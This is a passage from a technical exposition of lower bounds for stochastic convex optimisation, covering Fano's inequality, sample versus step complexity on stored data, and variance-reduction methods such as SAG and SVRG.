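The two oracles also return gradients of different sizes. Inside the cube, a gradient from Oracle A has one non-zero entry, of size c, while one from Oracle B has d entries of size c/d. The Euclidean length is c for A and c/√d for B, so under the same limit on length, B's functions can be √d times as steep as A's. This exactly offsets the extra tosses, and both oracles lead to the same bound. If the limit applies instead to the largest entry, B's functions can be d times as steep, and B gives the stronger bound. If it applies to the sum of the entries' absolute values, B's functions can be no steeper than A's, and A gives the stronger bound.

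### Fano's inequality

When there are thousands of candidate corners, the proof needs a way to relate the probability of identifying the right one to the information in the oracle's answers. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, call Fano's inequality the oldest such tool and arguably still the most versatile.

Let V be one of M equally likely possibilities. The uncertainty about V, its entropy, is log M. The mutual information between V and some data is the average amount by which the data reduce this uncertainty. Suppose a guess V̂ is wrong with probability P. Scarlett and Cevher explain the inequality with two questions whose answers would determine V once the guess is known.

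1. Is the guess correct? The answer is yes or no, so it carries an uncertainty of at most log 2.
2. If not, which other possibility is it? This question arises only a fraction P of the time, and then the uncertainty is at most log(M − 1).

The uncertainty left after the guess is therefore at most log 2 + P log M. The guess must have removed the rest, so if I is the mutual information between V and V̂,

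P ≥ 1 − (I + log 2)/log M.

For example, let M be 1,024 and let the data be n answers to yes-or-no questions, which carry at most n log 2 of information. By Fano's inequality, a guess can be right two times in three only if n is at least 6. The true minimum is 10, so the bound is loose, but it scales correctly with log M. With M = 2 the right-hand side of the inequality is never positive, which is why the one-coin argument used Le Cam's method.

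Two further facts limit I. A guess computed from the oracle's answers cannot contain more information about V than the answers do. Because the tosses in different rounds are independent once the corner is fixed, the information in T rounds is at most the sum of the information in each round. Agarwal and colleagues write this as an equality. The total can be smaller, because a later toss can partly repeat information from earlier ones, but the proof needs only the upper bound.

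The information in a single round is at most the largest divergence between the answers for two different corners. With ℓ tosses per round, that is at most 16ℓδ². Naming the corner with probability 2/3 therefore requires

16ℓTδ² ≥ ⅔ log M − log 2.

For d = 100, log M is at least 9.66, so the right-hand side is about 5.75. With Oracle A and δ = 0.01, each query adds at most 0.0016, so the algorithm needs about 3,600 queries.

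In general, log M grows in proportion to d, so with Oracle A, T must be at least of order d/δ². The error is of order cδ, so it is at least of order c√(d/T). For fewer than 11 dimensions, the right-hand side can be negative, and the proof uses the one-coin bound instead.

### Dimension and geometry

Agarwal and colleagues use the same framework to prove three theorems, for Lipschitz functions, strongly convex functions and functions with sparse minimisers. In the table, the allowed set contains the cube [−r, r]ᵈ, G limits the size of the oracle's gradients, α is the strong convexity constant, and k is the number of non-zero coordinates in the minimiser. The bounds omit constant factors and apply once T is large enough.

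| Functions | Size of a gradient | Minimax error at least of order |
|---|---|---|
| Convex and Lipschitz | Euclidean length, or sum of absolute entries | Gr√(d/T) |
| Convex and Lipschitz | Largest entry | Grd/√T |
| Also strongly convex | Sum of absolute entries | the smaller of G²/(αT) and Gr√(d/T) |
| Also strongly convex | Largest entry | the smaller of G²d/(αT) and Grd/√T |
| Convex and Lipschitz, with a k-sparse minimiser | Largest entry | Grk√(log(d/k)/T) |

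The Euclidean ball of radius R contains a cube with r = R/√d, whose corners touch the sphere. Putting this value of r into the first row cancels the dimension and leaves RG/√T, which matches the guarantee for one-pass SGD up to a constant. SGD also attains the first row on the cube itself, so the factor √d is a real effect of the set's shape.

When the limit applies to the largest entry, the method that matches the lower bound is mirror descent, a generalisation of SGD that Nemirovski and Yudin introduced. It replaces the squared Euclidean distance in the update with a measure of distance suited to the allowed set. For the second row, the match is up to a logarithmic factor.

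Strong convexity improves the rate because it reduces the excess risk of a wrong guess. Adding αw²/2 to the one-coin risk gives −2sδw + αw²/2. When 2δ ≤ α, the minimiser is 2sδ/α, and an algorithm that chooses w = 0 without guessing s has an excess risk of only 2δ²/α. Finding s still takes about 1/δ² tosses, so the error is of order 1/(αT). If α is very small, the rate is 1/√T until T is large enough for the 1/T rate to apply. The strongly convex theorem is narrower than the other two because it applies only to the cube itself, not to larger sets that contain it, and does not cover gradients measured by Euclidean length.

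For sparse minimisers, each sign can also be 0, and exactly k signs are non-zero. A small extra term δ|wᵢ| in each coordinate keeps the minimiser at 0 wherever the sign is 0. The logarithm in the bound comes from the number of ways to place the k non-zero signs among d coordinates. The factor d in the second row becomes k√(log(d/k)), which is about 26 when d = 10,000 and k = 10. Ignoring constants, the number of queries needed then falls by a factor of about 145,000. Mirror descent also attains this rate if k is small enough compared with d.

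### When the query affects the answer

In the coin proof, the algorithm can learn no more than the coin tosses, whichever point w it queries. With the Gaussian noise that Raginsky and Rakhlin study, some queries can be more informative than others, and an algorithm can use earlier answers to find them.

Their proof again starts by picking a function at random from a finite set whose members are hard to tell apart. The algorithm computes each query from earlier answers, so only the new answer in each round adds information about the function, and the total information is at most the sum of what each answer adds to the earlier ones. Scarlett and Cevher compare this with sending a message over a noisy channel with feedback, but there the sender knows the message, whereas an optimisation algorithm has to choose its queries without knowing the function.

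With noise of variance σ² in the value and in every coordinate of the slope, the divergence between the answers for functions f and g at w is

[(f(w) − g(w))² + ‖∇f(w) − ∇g(w)‖²]/(2σ²).

The maximum of this quantity over all queries and pairs gives a bound for every algorithm, however it chooses its queries. For convex Lipschitz functions on the unit ball, Raginsky and Rakhlin prove that an algorithm needs at least order dσ²/ε² queries. The functions in their proof are cones, each a multiple of the distance to one corner of a cube.

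The factor d is consistent with the dimension-free bound for the ball. Noise of variance σ² in each of d coordinates has an average squared length of dσ², which replaces G² in the formula (RG/ε)². If the total variance across all coordinates is σ² instead, the factor d disappears.

### Diminishing returns

A bound that assumes the most informative query in every round can overstate what an algorithm learns. For strongly convex and smooth functions with the same minimum value, Raginsky and Rakhlin show that the information gained in a round is at most a constant times the expected error at that round's query, divided by σ². At the minimiser of any of these functions, the slope is zero and the value is the common minimum, so the oracle's answer is pure noise.

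The parabola (w − θ)²/2 is a useful check because every query measures θ with the same accuracy. Each new measurement still adds less information than the last, because more of it repeats what the algorithm already knows. After t measurements, the next one adds about 1/(2t), which is 0.005 after a hundred measurements and 0.00005 after ten thousand.

This leads to a bound for methods that run indefinitely instead of stopping after a preset number of queries. Let εₜ be the worst-case expected error after t queries. To reach an error of ε_T on every function in the class, the method must distinguish on the order of (1/ε_T)^(d/2) parabolas, which takes information of order d log(1/ε_T). The information available is at most of order ε₁ + … + ε_T. If εₜ fell like 1/tᵖ for some p > 1, this sum would stay bounded while the information required kept growing, so the error of such methods cannot fall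 that fast.

The argument applies only to methods that use their current answer as their next query. SGD qualifies if it outputs its latest point, but not if it outputs an average of its points.

This restriction does not worsen the rate for parabolas, but it can worsen it greatly for flatter functions such as (w − θ)⁴, whose slope is almost zero near θ. A query at distance 1 from θ is 100 times as sensitive to a small change in θ as a query at distance 0.1. An algorithm that may query anywhere should therefore query well away from the minimum and move there only for its final output.

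Raginsky and Rakhlin measure performance on this problem by the expected squared error. Their lower bound on the number of queries needed to reduce this error to ε is of order ε^(−1/4) for arbitrary algorithms and ε^(−3/4) for methods that query their current answer. For ε = 10⁻⁸, these are 100 and a million queries, ignoring constants.

### The original constructions

Nemirovski and Yudin had proved the 1/√T bound without coins or Fano's inequality. For exact oracles they used the resisting oracle, and according to Raginsky and Rakhlin, they took a similar approach to noisy ones. Within the class, one of their noisy oracles adds noise only for two linear functions, f₀ and f₁ = −f₀, with slopes of size proportional to ε. For these two, it returns the true value and gradient, each divided by p, with a small probability p, and otherwise returns zero for both.

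Dividing by p makes the answers unbiased. If the oracle must have a bounded second moment, p can be as small as a constant times ε². Almost every answer is then blank, and the algorithm has to wait about 1/ε² queries for the first one that isn't, which identifies the function. The coin construction gives the same rate because each answer carries only a little information, so the algorithm needs about 1/ε² of them to identify the function.

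The construction with blank answers suits noise with rare, very large values. If only the moment of order 1.5 is bounded, the number of queries needed rises to order 1/ε³. The construction is too weak when higher moments are also bounded. With a bounded fourth moment, it gives a lower bound of only order ε^(−4/3). The coin proof still gives 1/ε² in that case, because its answers are bounded, so all their moments exist. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that bounding the noise's higher moments cannot improve the worst-case rate.

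The later theorems also improve on Nemirovski and Yudin's treatment of dimension. The earlier bound of order 1/√T applied when the allowed set was the unit ball of some norm and the Lipschitz condition used the matching norm. The later theorems allow combinations such as a cube with gradients of bounded Euclidean length, where the factor √d appears.

Yu and Zhang (2010), in *O(1/ε) Lower Bounds for Convex Optimization with Stochastic Oracles*, object to oracles chosen to make the problem hard, because in practice the person running the optimiser can often decide how the randomness enters. Their alternative to Oracle A picks a coordinate at random but returns its whole term, with the weights ½ + sᵢδ and ½ − sᵢδ, instead of tossing a coin. This oracle is also unbiased, and one answer reveals sᵢ. With d = 100, an algorithm sees every coordinate after about 520 queries on average and then knows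 the minimiser exactly, however small δ is.

A one-dimensional example shows that a more natural oracle does not allow faster rates for strongly convex functions, although Yu and Zhang had hoped it would. The example uses the squared loss (w − z)²/2 and an oracle that returns the sample z itself, so the output is an estimate of the mean of z. By the Cramér–Rao inequality, a classical lower limit on the variance of estimators, the error cannot fall faster than 1/t for every possible mean.

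The proof assumes that the estimate's average converges to the true mean, whatever that mean is, and that the estimate's bias varies smoothly with the mean. Then for every method there is at least one distribution on which its error does not fall faster than 1/t. This distribution stays the same as t grows, unlike the hard coin, whose bias toward heads or tails has to shrink as T grows.

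## Which parts of the bound hold for stored data

Each call to the noisy oracle supplies a new example and evaluates its loss at one point. A learner with a stored dataset has only n examples, but it can compute any number of gradients on them. A lower bound of T queries can therefore mean that the learner needs T independent examples or that it needs T gradient steps. The coin proof limits what a learner can achieve with n examples, but not how quickly it can minimise the training risk on them.

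### Rereading adds no information

Suppose a file S holds n tosses of the coin with unknown sign s. The loss −zw is fully known once the toss z is known, so the file is worth exactly as much as n answers from the global oracle. A learning procedure computes its output ŵ from the file, perhaps with some random numbers of its own for shuffling. It may sort the tosses, go through them a thousand times, minimise the training risk or add a penalty. Once the file is fixed, nothing it does depends any further on s. The data-processing inequality applies to every such case:

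I(s; ŵ) ≤ I(s; S),

where I is the mutual information. To prove it, split the information that S and ŵ together carry about s into the part from S and the part that ŵ adds for someone who already has S. The second part is zero, so the pair carries I(s; S), and ŵ alone cannot carry more than the pair. The same proof works if ŵ stands for the complete record of a million queries to the file.

The coin proof adds up the information gained in each round, which is at most 16δ² per toss. Every round can add information if the tosses are fresh, but rereading a stored toss adds none because the program already has the result. With n stored tosses, the total is therefore at most 16nδ², however large T is.

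For example, a program that goes through 312 stored tosses a thousand times makes 312,000 queries. If these were all fresh tosses of a coin with δ = 0.01, the majority would almost never be wrong. With only 312 different tosses, every procedure is wrong at least a quarter of the time on at least one of the two coins, and the majority is wrong about 36 per cent of the time.

The lower bound of 0.088/√n on the expected excess risk thus holds for any procedure, including ERM, regularised ERM and multi-pass SGD. Scarlett and Cevher call results of this kind "algorithm-independent impossibility results". Agarwal and colleagues' theorem still holds when the oracle returns a whole random function, and they describe it as "close in spirit to a statistical sample complexity lower bound". They add that second and higher derivatives do not help either, so the same limit applies to methods that use curvature,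 such as Newton's.

### Steps on stored data

Now count steps instead, and suppose that 5,100 of 10,000 stored tosses are +1. The training risk is

F_S(w) = −0.02w,

and its gradient is −0.02 everywhere. Gradient descent from w = 0 with a step size of 50 moves to w = 1, which is the exact minimiser, in a single step. If the coin bound applied to steps on the training risk, an expected error of one millionth would take at least 7.8 billion of them. The single step does read all 10,000 tosses, but that is still far below 7.8 billion.

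The bound fails here because the proof assumes fresh noise at every query. A program with stored data can return to an example and get the same noise again. For the squared loss (w − z)²/2, the gradient is w − z. If the program evaluates this gradient at two points w and w′ on the same example, the difference is exactly w − w′, because z cancels. If it uses two different examples, the difference also contains noise of variance 2σ². The variance-reduction methods in the next section use this cancellation.

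A program can also give up this advantage by drawing tosses from the file at random and keeping no record of which ones it has seen. Agarwal and colleagues point out that drawing stored examples at random gives an unbiased noisy oracle for the training risk. Each draw is then a toss of a new coin whose average is the average of the file. The coin bound applies to the program's training error, but only for a limited number of draws. If the file holds an even number n of tosses, its average is either zero or at least 2/n in size, so any bias in the new coin cannot be arbitrarily small. Somewhat more than n² draws are almost certainly enough to identify which side is more common in the file. For n = 10,000 that is more than 100 million draws, whereas reading the file in order takes only 10,000 reads.

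The resisting oracle gives a separate lower bound on steps, which needs no noise. In high dimension this bound is the same (RG/ε)² as in the coin proof, so the two are easy to confuse. It applies to methods that learn about the training risk only through values and gradients at the points they visit. A program that holds the data is not limited to those queries. For instance, if each loss is a maximum of linear functions, the program can pass the whole problem to a linear-programming solver.

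### The best method on the worst problem

The minimax error is the error of the best method, so a simple procedure may do far worse. Suppose SGD is run on the coin problem with a step size of 2 and outputs its last point. Each step moves w to one end of the interval, so the output depends only on the last toss. With δ = 0.01, it is at the wrong end 49 per cent of the time, and the expected excess risk is about 0.02 however many tosses are in the file. With 10,000 tosses, choosing the end by majority instead gives an expected excess risk of about 0.0009. Some standard procedures, including gradient descent on the full training risk, also overfit on certain problems where other methods succeed, as a later section describes.

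A particular data source may also be much easier than the worst one. With δ = 0.25, the coin comes up +1 three times in four if s is +1 and one time in four if s is −1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority of 100 tosses is wrong less than four times in a million, so the expected excess risk is below 0.000004. The lower bound for n = 100 is 0.0088, but it is derived from a coin with a bias of about 0.018.

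### A hard problem that stays fixed

The hard coin changes with n, whereas someone who keeps collecting data from one source faces a single distribution. Hinder and Jiang (2026) show in *Asymptotic Lower Bounds for Continuous Optimization* that the rate eventually improves on 1/√n for every fixed problem, but that the size of the improvement cannot be guaranteed in advance.

The positive result is a two-stage method for convex Lipschitz losses in any finite dimension. On every fixed problem, its expected excess risk multiplied by √n tends to zero.

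1. Half the examples go to SGD with a small penalty on the length of w. The result gives an estimate R₁ of how far the minimiser is from the starting point.
2. The other half go to a series of rounds. Round k searches a ball of radius R₁/k³ around the previous round's answer, using about 0.3n/k² examples.

By the usual guarantee, round k adds an error of order R₁G/(k²√n), so the late rounds add very little. However, a ball may shrink too fast and exclude the minimiser. In finite dimension, a point with low enough excess risk must lie close to a minimiser of the given function. For any fixed number of rounds, the minimiser therefore very probably stays inside the balls once n is large enough, and the error then comes only from late rounds. The required n depends on the function, so the method has no uniform rate better than 1/√n.

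The negative result uses a one-dimensional problem built from an infinite sequence of biased coins. The direction of the first coin's bias determines whether the minimiser lies in the leftmost or the rightmost quarter of the interval from −1 to 1. The second coin's bias does the same within that quarter, and so on. Later coins are closer to fair, and their tosses appear less often in the data. However much data the learner has, it cannot yet tell which way some of the later coins are biased.

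Hinder and Jiang choose the biases and frequencies to suit any function ρ(n) that decreases to zero, however slowly. They draw the coin outcomes at random once and then keep them fixed. For infinitely many n, every method has an excess risk of at least ρ(n)/√n with probability at least 1/6. So for every method there is at least one fixed problem on which its expected excess risk is of order ρ(n)/√n for infinitely many n. This holds even if the method is given all the loss functions and unlimited computing power. Only the distribution is unknown, so the limit comes from the number of examples.

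Letting the worst problem change with the budget makes little difference to the guarantees when the budget counts examples, but a large difference when it counts steps on one stored dataset. The training risk is a single function of d parameters, and the centre-of-gravity method reduces its error exponentially once the number of steps T is large compared with d. For linear predictors, the training risk depends on w only through n predictions, so at most n directions matter even if d is far larger. Hinder and Jiang construct fixed Lipschitz functions on which the error of first-order methods stays close to 1/√T however large T grows, but these functions need infinitely many dimensions. The construction places a hard function for each budget in its own block of coordinates and adds the blocks with shrinking weights.

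They also warn against relying on limits of this kind in machine learning, where people rarely keep the function fixed while the data grow without end. For example, when a developer trains a series of language models, each sized optimally for its computing budget, the model changes along with the number of steps.

### When local queries cost more than examples

For Lipschitz losses on a Euclidean ball, a learner needs about as many examples as noisy gradient queries, as one-pass SGD shows. The two counts can differ enormously when the goal is instead to find a point where the gradient of the population risk has length at most ε. Foster and colleagues studied this goal partly because it is the usual one for non-convex functions, whose minimum may be too hard to find. For convex functions, an exact minimiser has zero gradient, but a near-minimiser can still have a large one, as with the function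 |w|, which has slope 1 at w = 0.000001.

Let H be the largest rate at which the gradient of F can change, R the distance from the starting point to a minimiser, and σ² the variance of the gradient on a random example. The table gives the orders of magnitude that Foster and colleagues report, partly from earlier work.

| Oracle | Queries needed | Queries that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Exact first-order | √(HR/ε) | √(HR/ε), times logarithms |
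| Global, one example per query | σ²/ε² | (σ²/ε²) log³(HR/ε) |
| Noisy first-order | √(HR/ε) + (σ²/ε²) log(HR/ε) | √(HR/ε) + σ²/ε², times logarithms |

Up to logarithms, the last row is the sum of the other two. For a learner with noisy local queries, the bound has an optimisation term, which would remain without noise, and a sample term, which would remain even if the learner saw whole loss functions. Foster and colleagues note that the same decomposition holds for many standard problem classes. With stored data, the sample term is still a lower bound on the number of examples needed. The optimisation term is a lower bound on the work of methods that query the function only locally, and more data do not remove it.

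The noiseless case shows why a learner can need far fewer examples than gradient queries. If σ = 0, every example has the same gradient as F at every point, so one example reveals F up to a constant, and the learner can work out the minimiser from the formula. A method restricted to gradients at single points still needs about √(HR/ε) queries, even though each answer is exact.

The sample bound depends on H only through a logarithm, so the gap between the two counts is exponential in H. But the logarithm is cubed, so the advantage appears only when HR/ε is very large. If we ignore constant factors and set HR/ε = 10¹⁶ and σ/ε = 10, the logarithm is 36.8 and its cube is about 50,000. Roughly 5 million examples then suffice, while at least 100 million noisy local queries are needed. With HR/ε = 10⁸ and the same noise, the upper bound on examples is about 625,000 and the lower bound on local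 queries is only about 12,000, so the bounds do not establish any advantage for examples.

Both upper bounds rest on recursive regularisation, which Zeyuan Allen-Zhu introduced in 2018. A simpler approach is to run SGD until the excess risk is low enough that the gradient must also be small, by smoothness. In the example with HR/ε = 10¹⁶, this takes about 10³⁴ queries by the standard analysis. Allen-Zhu's method reduces the number to about 10¹⁶, and the version by Foster and colleagues reduces it to about 10⁸, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

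1. Add a weak quadratic penalty to F, with a weight λ of about ε/R. This gives the function some curvature and barely changes its gradient.
2. Minimise the result approximately. Then add a further penalty that pulls towards the answer just found.
3. Repeat, doubling the weight of the new penalty each time, until it is comparable to H.

The number of rounds K is about log₂(HR/ε), or 53 in the example. In each round, Foster and colleagues run an accelerated form of SGD if the learner makes noisy local queries, and ERM on a fresh share of the data if it has a set of examples.

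A short calculation explains the cubed logarithm. Suppose each of the K rounds uses m/K examples, and round t has an objective with curvature at least λₜ. At the minimiser of the round's population objective, the gradient of its training objective is zero on average and has typical length σ/√(m/K). Since the training objective also has curvature at least λₜ, its minimiser lies within about σ/(λₜ√(m/K)) of that point. The next penalty is therefore off-centre by this distance. Its weight is proportional to λₜ, so it disturbs the gradient by about σ/√(m/K), which does not depend on λₜ. Over K rounds the disturbances add up to at most Kσ/√(m/K), which is below ε once m is about σ²K³/ε².

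The calculation needs the loss on every example to be convex, because otherwise the training objective might not have the required curvature. Foster and colleagues assume this for the sample bound, but they need only F to be convex for the bound on noisy local queries.

Using fewer examples takes more computation. Each round of ERM minimises an average over stored examples, and the gradient counts that Foster and colleagues give for a round add up to about σ²/ε² + (σ/ε)√(HR/ε) single-example gradients, times logarithmic factors. (Their stated total omits R, which must be a slip, because the total would then depend on the unit of length.) In the example, that is about a billion gradients, ten times the 100 million needed by the method that uses each example once.

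In one dimension, smoothness is unnecessary. For a Lipschitz function, order σ² log(G/ε)/ε² examples suffice, whereas no number of local queries guarantees a small slope if F has a sharp corner at its minimum. The points where F has slope at most ε form an interval. If the training risk has nearly the same slope as F at both ends of this interval, the minimiser of the training risk falls inside it. The method runs ERM on several independent batches and keeps the answer with the smallest slope on a separate validation sample. Foster and colleagues leave open whether smoothness matters in two or more dimensions, and how many gradients a learner would need if it could evaluate the same example at several points. Such access lies between the noisy local oracle and the global one.

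### Optimisation cost and sample size for linear predictors

A result in the other direction starts from the number of oracle queries needed for optimisation and bounds the number of examples needed for learning. *On Convex Optimization, Fat Shattering and Learning*, by Srebro and Sridharan, considers linear predictors. Each example has an input x and a label y, the prediction is the weighted sum w·x, and the loss is convex and 1-Lipschitz in the prediction. The gradient of the training risk is an average of the inputs, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. If the set X of possible inputs is convex and symmetric about the origin, this average also lies in X. Minimising the training risk is therefore a case of minimising, over the set W of allowed weight vectors, a convex function whose gradients all lie in X.

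The fat-shattering dimension, which measures how flexible a class of predictors is, links optimisation and learning here. At scale β, it is the largest number m of inputs that can be given thresholds so that, however the inputs are marked "above" or "below", some w in W puts each prediction on the marked side of its threshold by more than β/2. A class that can fit many inputs in every pattern takes many examples to learn.

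Srebro and Sridharan prove that coming within β of the minimum, for every convex function on W with gradients in X, takes at least as many local queries as the fat-shattering dimension at scale 2β. The proof again uses a resisting oracle. Take m such inputs xᵢ with thresholds tᵢ, and let

F(w) = max over i ≤ m of sᵢ(tᵢ − w·xᵢ),

where the oracle fixes the signs sᵢ one at a time so that F is never negative at a query. Whatever signs result, some w in W puts every prediction on the right side by more than β, and F is below −β there. Nemirovski's maximum of signed coordinates is the case where the inputs are the coordinate axes and the thresholds are zero. On the unit ball, the margin for m axes is 1/√m, so the bound for β = 0.01 is just under 10,000 queries.

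Learning theory supplies the other half, because a small fat-shattering dimension guarantees that ERM learns from few examples. Srebro combines the two. Suppose that some method minimises every function in the class to within V/T^(1/q) after T exact local queries, for some q ≥ 2. Then n examples bring the excess risk of ERM down to at most

36 V log^1.5(n)/n^(1/q).

The number of examples needed is therefore at most the number of queries needed, up to logarithmic factors. The premise is strong, because the method must be fast on the whole class of functions, not just on one training set. The constants are also too large for practical use. For the Euclidean ball, where V = RG and q = 2, the formula gives a bound of about 10RG at n = 10,000, but the excess risk can never exceed 2RG. The direct argument from uniform convergence gives a small multiple of RG/√n.

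The condition q ≥ 2 restricts the conclusion to optimisation rates of 1/√T or slower. Without it the conclusion would be false, because bisection on an interval needs far fewer exact queries than the coin problem needs examples.

Faster rates are also possible in high dimension, such as the 1/T rate of Loginov and colleagues for sets that limit the sum of the coordinates' absolute values. Bullins, Guzmán and colleagues (2026), in *The First-Order Oracle Complexity of Lipschitz Convex Optimization in Nondual Settings*, prove rates faster than 1/√T for a family of sets that includes these. The coin problem fits into Loginov and colleagues' sets along a single axis, so learning still takes order 1/ε² examples. For ε = 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms, optimisation at the 1/T rate takes a thousand exact queries, while learning takes a million examples. Computing each exact gradient of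 the training risk requires reading the whole dataset, so the thousand queries still take considerable computing time.

Bullins and colleagues replace a step in the usual analysis of gradient methods. Each query gives a tangent that lies below F everywhere, and the usual analysis compares the method's queries with the average of these tangents at w⋆. An argument that does this for an arbitrary sequence of losses cannot give a rate better than 1/√T. Their proof uses the maximum of the tangents instead, which is also below F but closer to it. The algorithm that follows from the proof takes time exponential in both T and d, and they leave an efficient one to a later paper.

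Sridharan (2012), in *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint*, asked whether the fat-shattering dimension also gives an upper bound on the number of queries. If it does, a class that is easy to learn is also easy to optimise, at least with unlimited computation between queries. Bullins and colleagues prove an upper bound in terms of the sequential fat-shattering dimension, in which each input may depend on the marks given to earlier ones. This dimension is never smaller than the ordinary one. The two agree up to logarithms for the family of sets in their paper, so the question is settled for that family but remains open in general.

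## Faster training by revisiting stored examples

The training risk F_S is an average of n functions that the learner can evaluate at will, and minimising such an average is called finite-sum optimisation. Algorithms are usually compared by the number of single-example gradients they compute, and one gradient of F_S requires n of them. Suppose for now that each f(·,zᵢ) is convex with a gradient that changes at a rate of at most L, and that F_S is α-strongly convex, perhaps because of a penalty on the squared length of w. The ratio κ = L/α is the condition number. When κ is large, F_S may curve much more in some directions than in others, and a step short enough for the sharply curved directions makes slow progress along the flat ones.

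Gradient descent with step size 1/L removes at least a fraction 1/κ of the remaining error per step. It therefore needs about κ log(1/ε) steps, or nκ log(1/ε) single-example gradients, to reduce the error to a fraction ε of its initial value.

An SGD step on a random stored example takes much less computation than a full-gradient step, but SGD converges slowly near the minimum, where the gradients of the individual examples average to zero without being zero themselves. Take two examples with losses w²/2 and 3(w − 4)²/2. The training risk is lowest at w = 3, where the two slopes are 3 and −3. Even if SGD starts at 3, its first step, with step size η, moves it away by 3η. To converge, SGD has to shrink its step size roughly like 1/t, where t is the number of steps, and then the error also falls only like 1/t.

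This is the best possible rate for a method that treats the random draws only as a noisy oracle. But a program that draws examples from a file can also identify each one and look up what it previously computed on it.

### Remembering old gradients

*A Stochastic Gradient Method with an Exponential Convergence Rate* (Le Roux, Schmidt and Bach, 2012) introduced the first method that uses this memory to make the error fall exponentially, with an amount of computation per step that does not grow with n. The stochastic average gradient method (SAG) keeps a table of the latest gradient computed on each example. At every step it draws an example, replaces that example's entry with the gradient at the current w, and takes a gradient step using the average of the whole table. Most entries are slightly out of date, but they become accurate as w converges.

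If n is at least 8κ, then after a first pass of ordinary SGD, each pass of SAG multiplies the bound on the training error by about 0.88. Le Roux and colleagues compare this with gradient descent and Nesterov's accelerated method, which both take a full pass per step, for n = 100,000 and κ = 10,000. Each step multiplies the bound by 0.9996 for gradient descent and by 0.99 for the accelerated method. At these rates, reducing the error by a factor of a million takes about 34,500 passes with gradient descent, 1,400 with the accelerated method and 110 with SAG.

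SAG beats the lower bound for exact gradients, which for these numbers is a factor of 0.96 per pass. It can do so because that bound applies to methods that query only the average F_S, and SAG queries the individual losses.

In general, the table stores n gradients of d numbers each. For linear predictors, one number per example is enough, because each gradient is the known input multiplied by that number.

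### SVRG step by step

*Accelerating Stochastic Gradient Descent using Predictive Variance Reduction*, by Johnson and Zhang, introduces stochastic variance reduced gradient (SVRG), a method that works in stages and does not need the table.

1. Save the current w as a snapshot w̃, and compute the full gradient g̃ = ∇F_S(w̃). This takes n single-example gradients.
2. Repeat m times: draw an example i at random and set w ← w − η[∇f(w,zᵢ) − ∇f(w̃,zᵢ) + g̃].
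3. Choose one of the points visited in step 2 at random as the next snapshot, and return to step 1.

The bracket in step 2 is an unbiased estimate of ∇F_S(w), because ∇f(w̃,zᵢ) averages to g̃ over the examples and the last two terms then cancel. These terms also remove most of the noise. In the two-example problem, suppose the snapshot is 2.9, where the full gradient is −0.2. At w = 3, the corrected gradient is 3 − 2.9 − 0.2 = −0.1 on the first example and −3 + 3.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 on the second. The noise falls from 3 to 0.1, or to 0.01 with a snapshot at 2.99. As w and the snapshot both approach the minimiser, the noise vanishes, so the step size can stay constant.

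To turn this into a rate, Johnson and Zhang first bound how far the individual gradients can be from their values at the minimiser ŵ. If a smooth convex loss has a very different gradient at w than at ŵ, its value at w must lie well above its tangent at ŵ. Averaged over the examples, the slopes of these tangents cancel, since ∇F_S(ŵ) = 0, which leaves

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇f(w,zᵢ) − ∇f(ŵ,zᵢ)‖² ≤ 2L[F_S(w) − F_S(ŵ)].

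It follows that the corrected gradient has an expected squared length of at most 4L times the sum of the training errors at w and at w̃. In the proof for one-pass SGD, the corresponding quantity was G², which never shrinks. The rest of the argument follows the squared distance to the minimiser, as before, and shows that each stage multiplies the expected training error by at most

1/(αη(1 − 2Lη)m) + 2Lη/(1 − 2Lη).

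With η = 0.1/L and m = 50κ, both terms are 1/4, so each stage halves the error. Each stage computes n + 2m gradients, and there are log₂(1/ε) stages, so the total number of gradients is of order (n + κ) log(1/ε).

Johnson and Zhang tested SVRG by training logistic regression on images of handwritten digits. SGD with a constant step size levelled off above the minimum, while SVRG's training error kept falling exponentially with a step size five times the largest constant one they show for SGD.

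### What the three methods cost

Kakade's *Optimization for Big data* compares how much computation the three methods need. The last column uses n = 10⁵, κ = 10³ and ε = 10⁻⁶, and ignores constant factors.

| Method | Single-example gradients | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | nκ log(1/ε) | 1.4 billion |
| SGD on random stored examples | κ/ε | 1 billion |
| SVRG | (n + κ) log(1/ε) | 1.4 million |

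With the constants from the proof, SVRG needs 20 stages of 200,000 gradients each. The total of 4 million gradients is equivalent to 40 passes over the data.

The comparison is a little unfair to gradient descent, because the number of gradients it needs depends on the curvature of the average loss. SVRG's guarantee depends on the largest curvature of any single example, which can be up to n times greater. If one example has curvature L in some direction and the others have almost none, the average loss has curvature of only about L/n in that direction. Gradient descent then needs about κ log(1/ε) single-example gradients, and SVRG has no advantage.

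### Lower bounds when the algorithm chooses the example

SAG and SVRG are faster than the noisy-oracle bound allows, so a lower bound for stored data needs a different oracle. Woodworth and Srebro (2016), in *Tight Complexity Bounds for Optimizing Composite Objectives*, let the algorithm submit a point w and an index i. The oracle returns the exact value and gradient of f(·,zᵢ) at w. It also returns the point u that minimises f(u,zᵢ) plus a chosen multiple of ‖u − w‖², and u carries information about the loss far from w. This oracle is deterministic, so any randomness comes from the algorithm.

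Knowing which example a subgradient came from matters a great deal. Woodworth and Srebro cite an observation by Shai Shalev-Shwartz that an algorithm needs order n² queries to optimise well if it receives subgradients of random examples without this information.

Their proofs use chains like Nesterov's, in which the algorithm must find each link before it can see the next. Against a deterministic algorithm, a resisting oracle can place the next link only in examples that the algorithm will not query soon. Finding each link then takes about n/2 queries, and the total is of order n√κ log(1/ε), up to logarithms of κ. Accelerated gradient descent attains this bound, so a deterministic method gains little from querying examples separately.

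A randomised algorithm is harder to obstruct. If half the examples contain the next link, it finds one after two draws on average. If only one example contains the link, finding it takes order n draws, but the link then has only a weight of 1/n in the training risk and hardly affects it. Woodworth and Srebro therefore use n/2 separate chains, each in its own coordinates and split between two examples, which hold alternate links. The algorithm has to make progress on a large share of the chains. Since each chain has a weight of about 1/n while the strong convexity applies in full, the condition number of a single chain is about κ/n, and it takes about √(κ/n) log(1/ε) queries. Together the chains take √(nκ) log(1/ε), and the lower bound is

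n + √(nκ) log(1/ε),

again up to logarithms of the parameters. Accelerated versions of SVRG match it up to logarithmic factors. They improve on plain SVRG only when κ is larger than n. With n = 10⁵ and κ = 10⁹, for example, they need about a hundred times fewer gradients.

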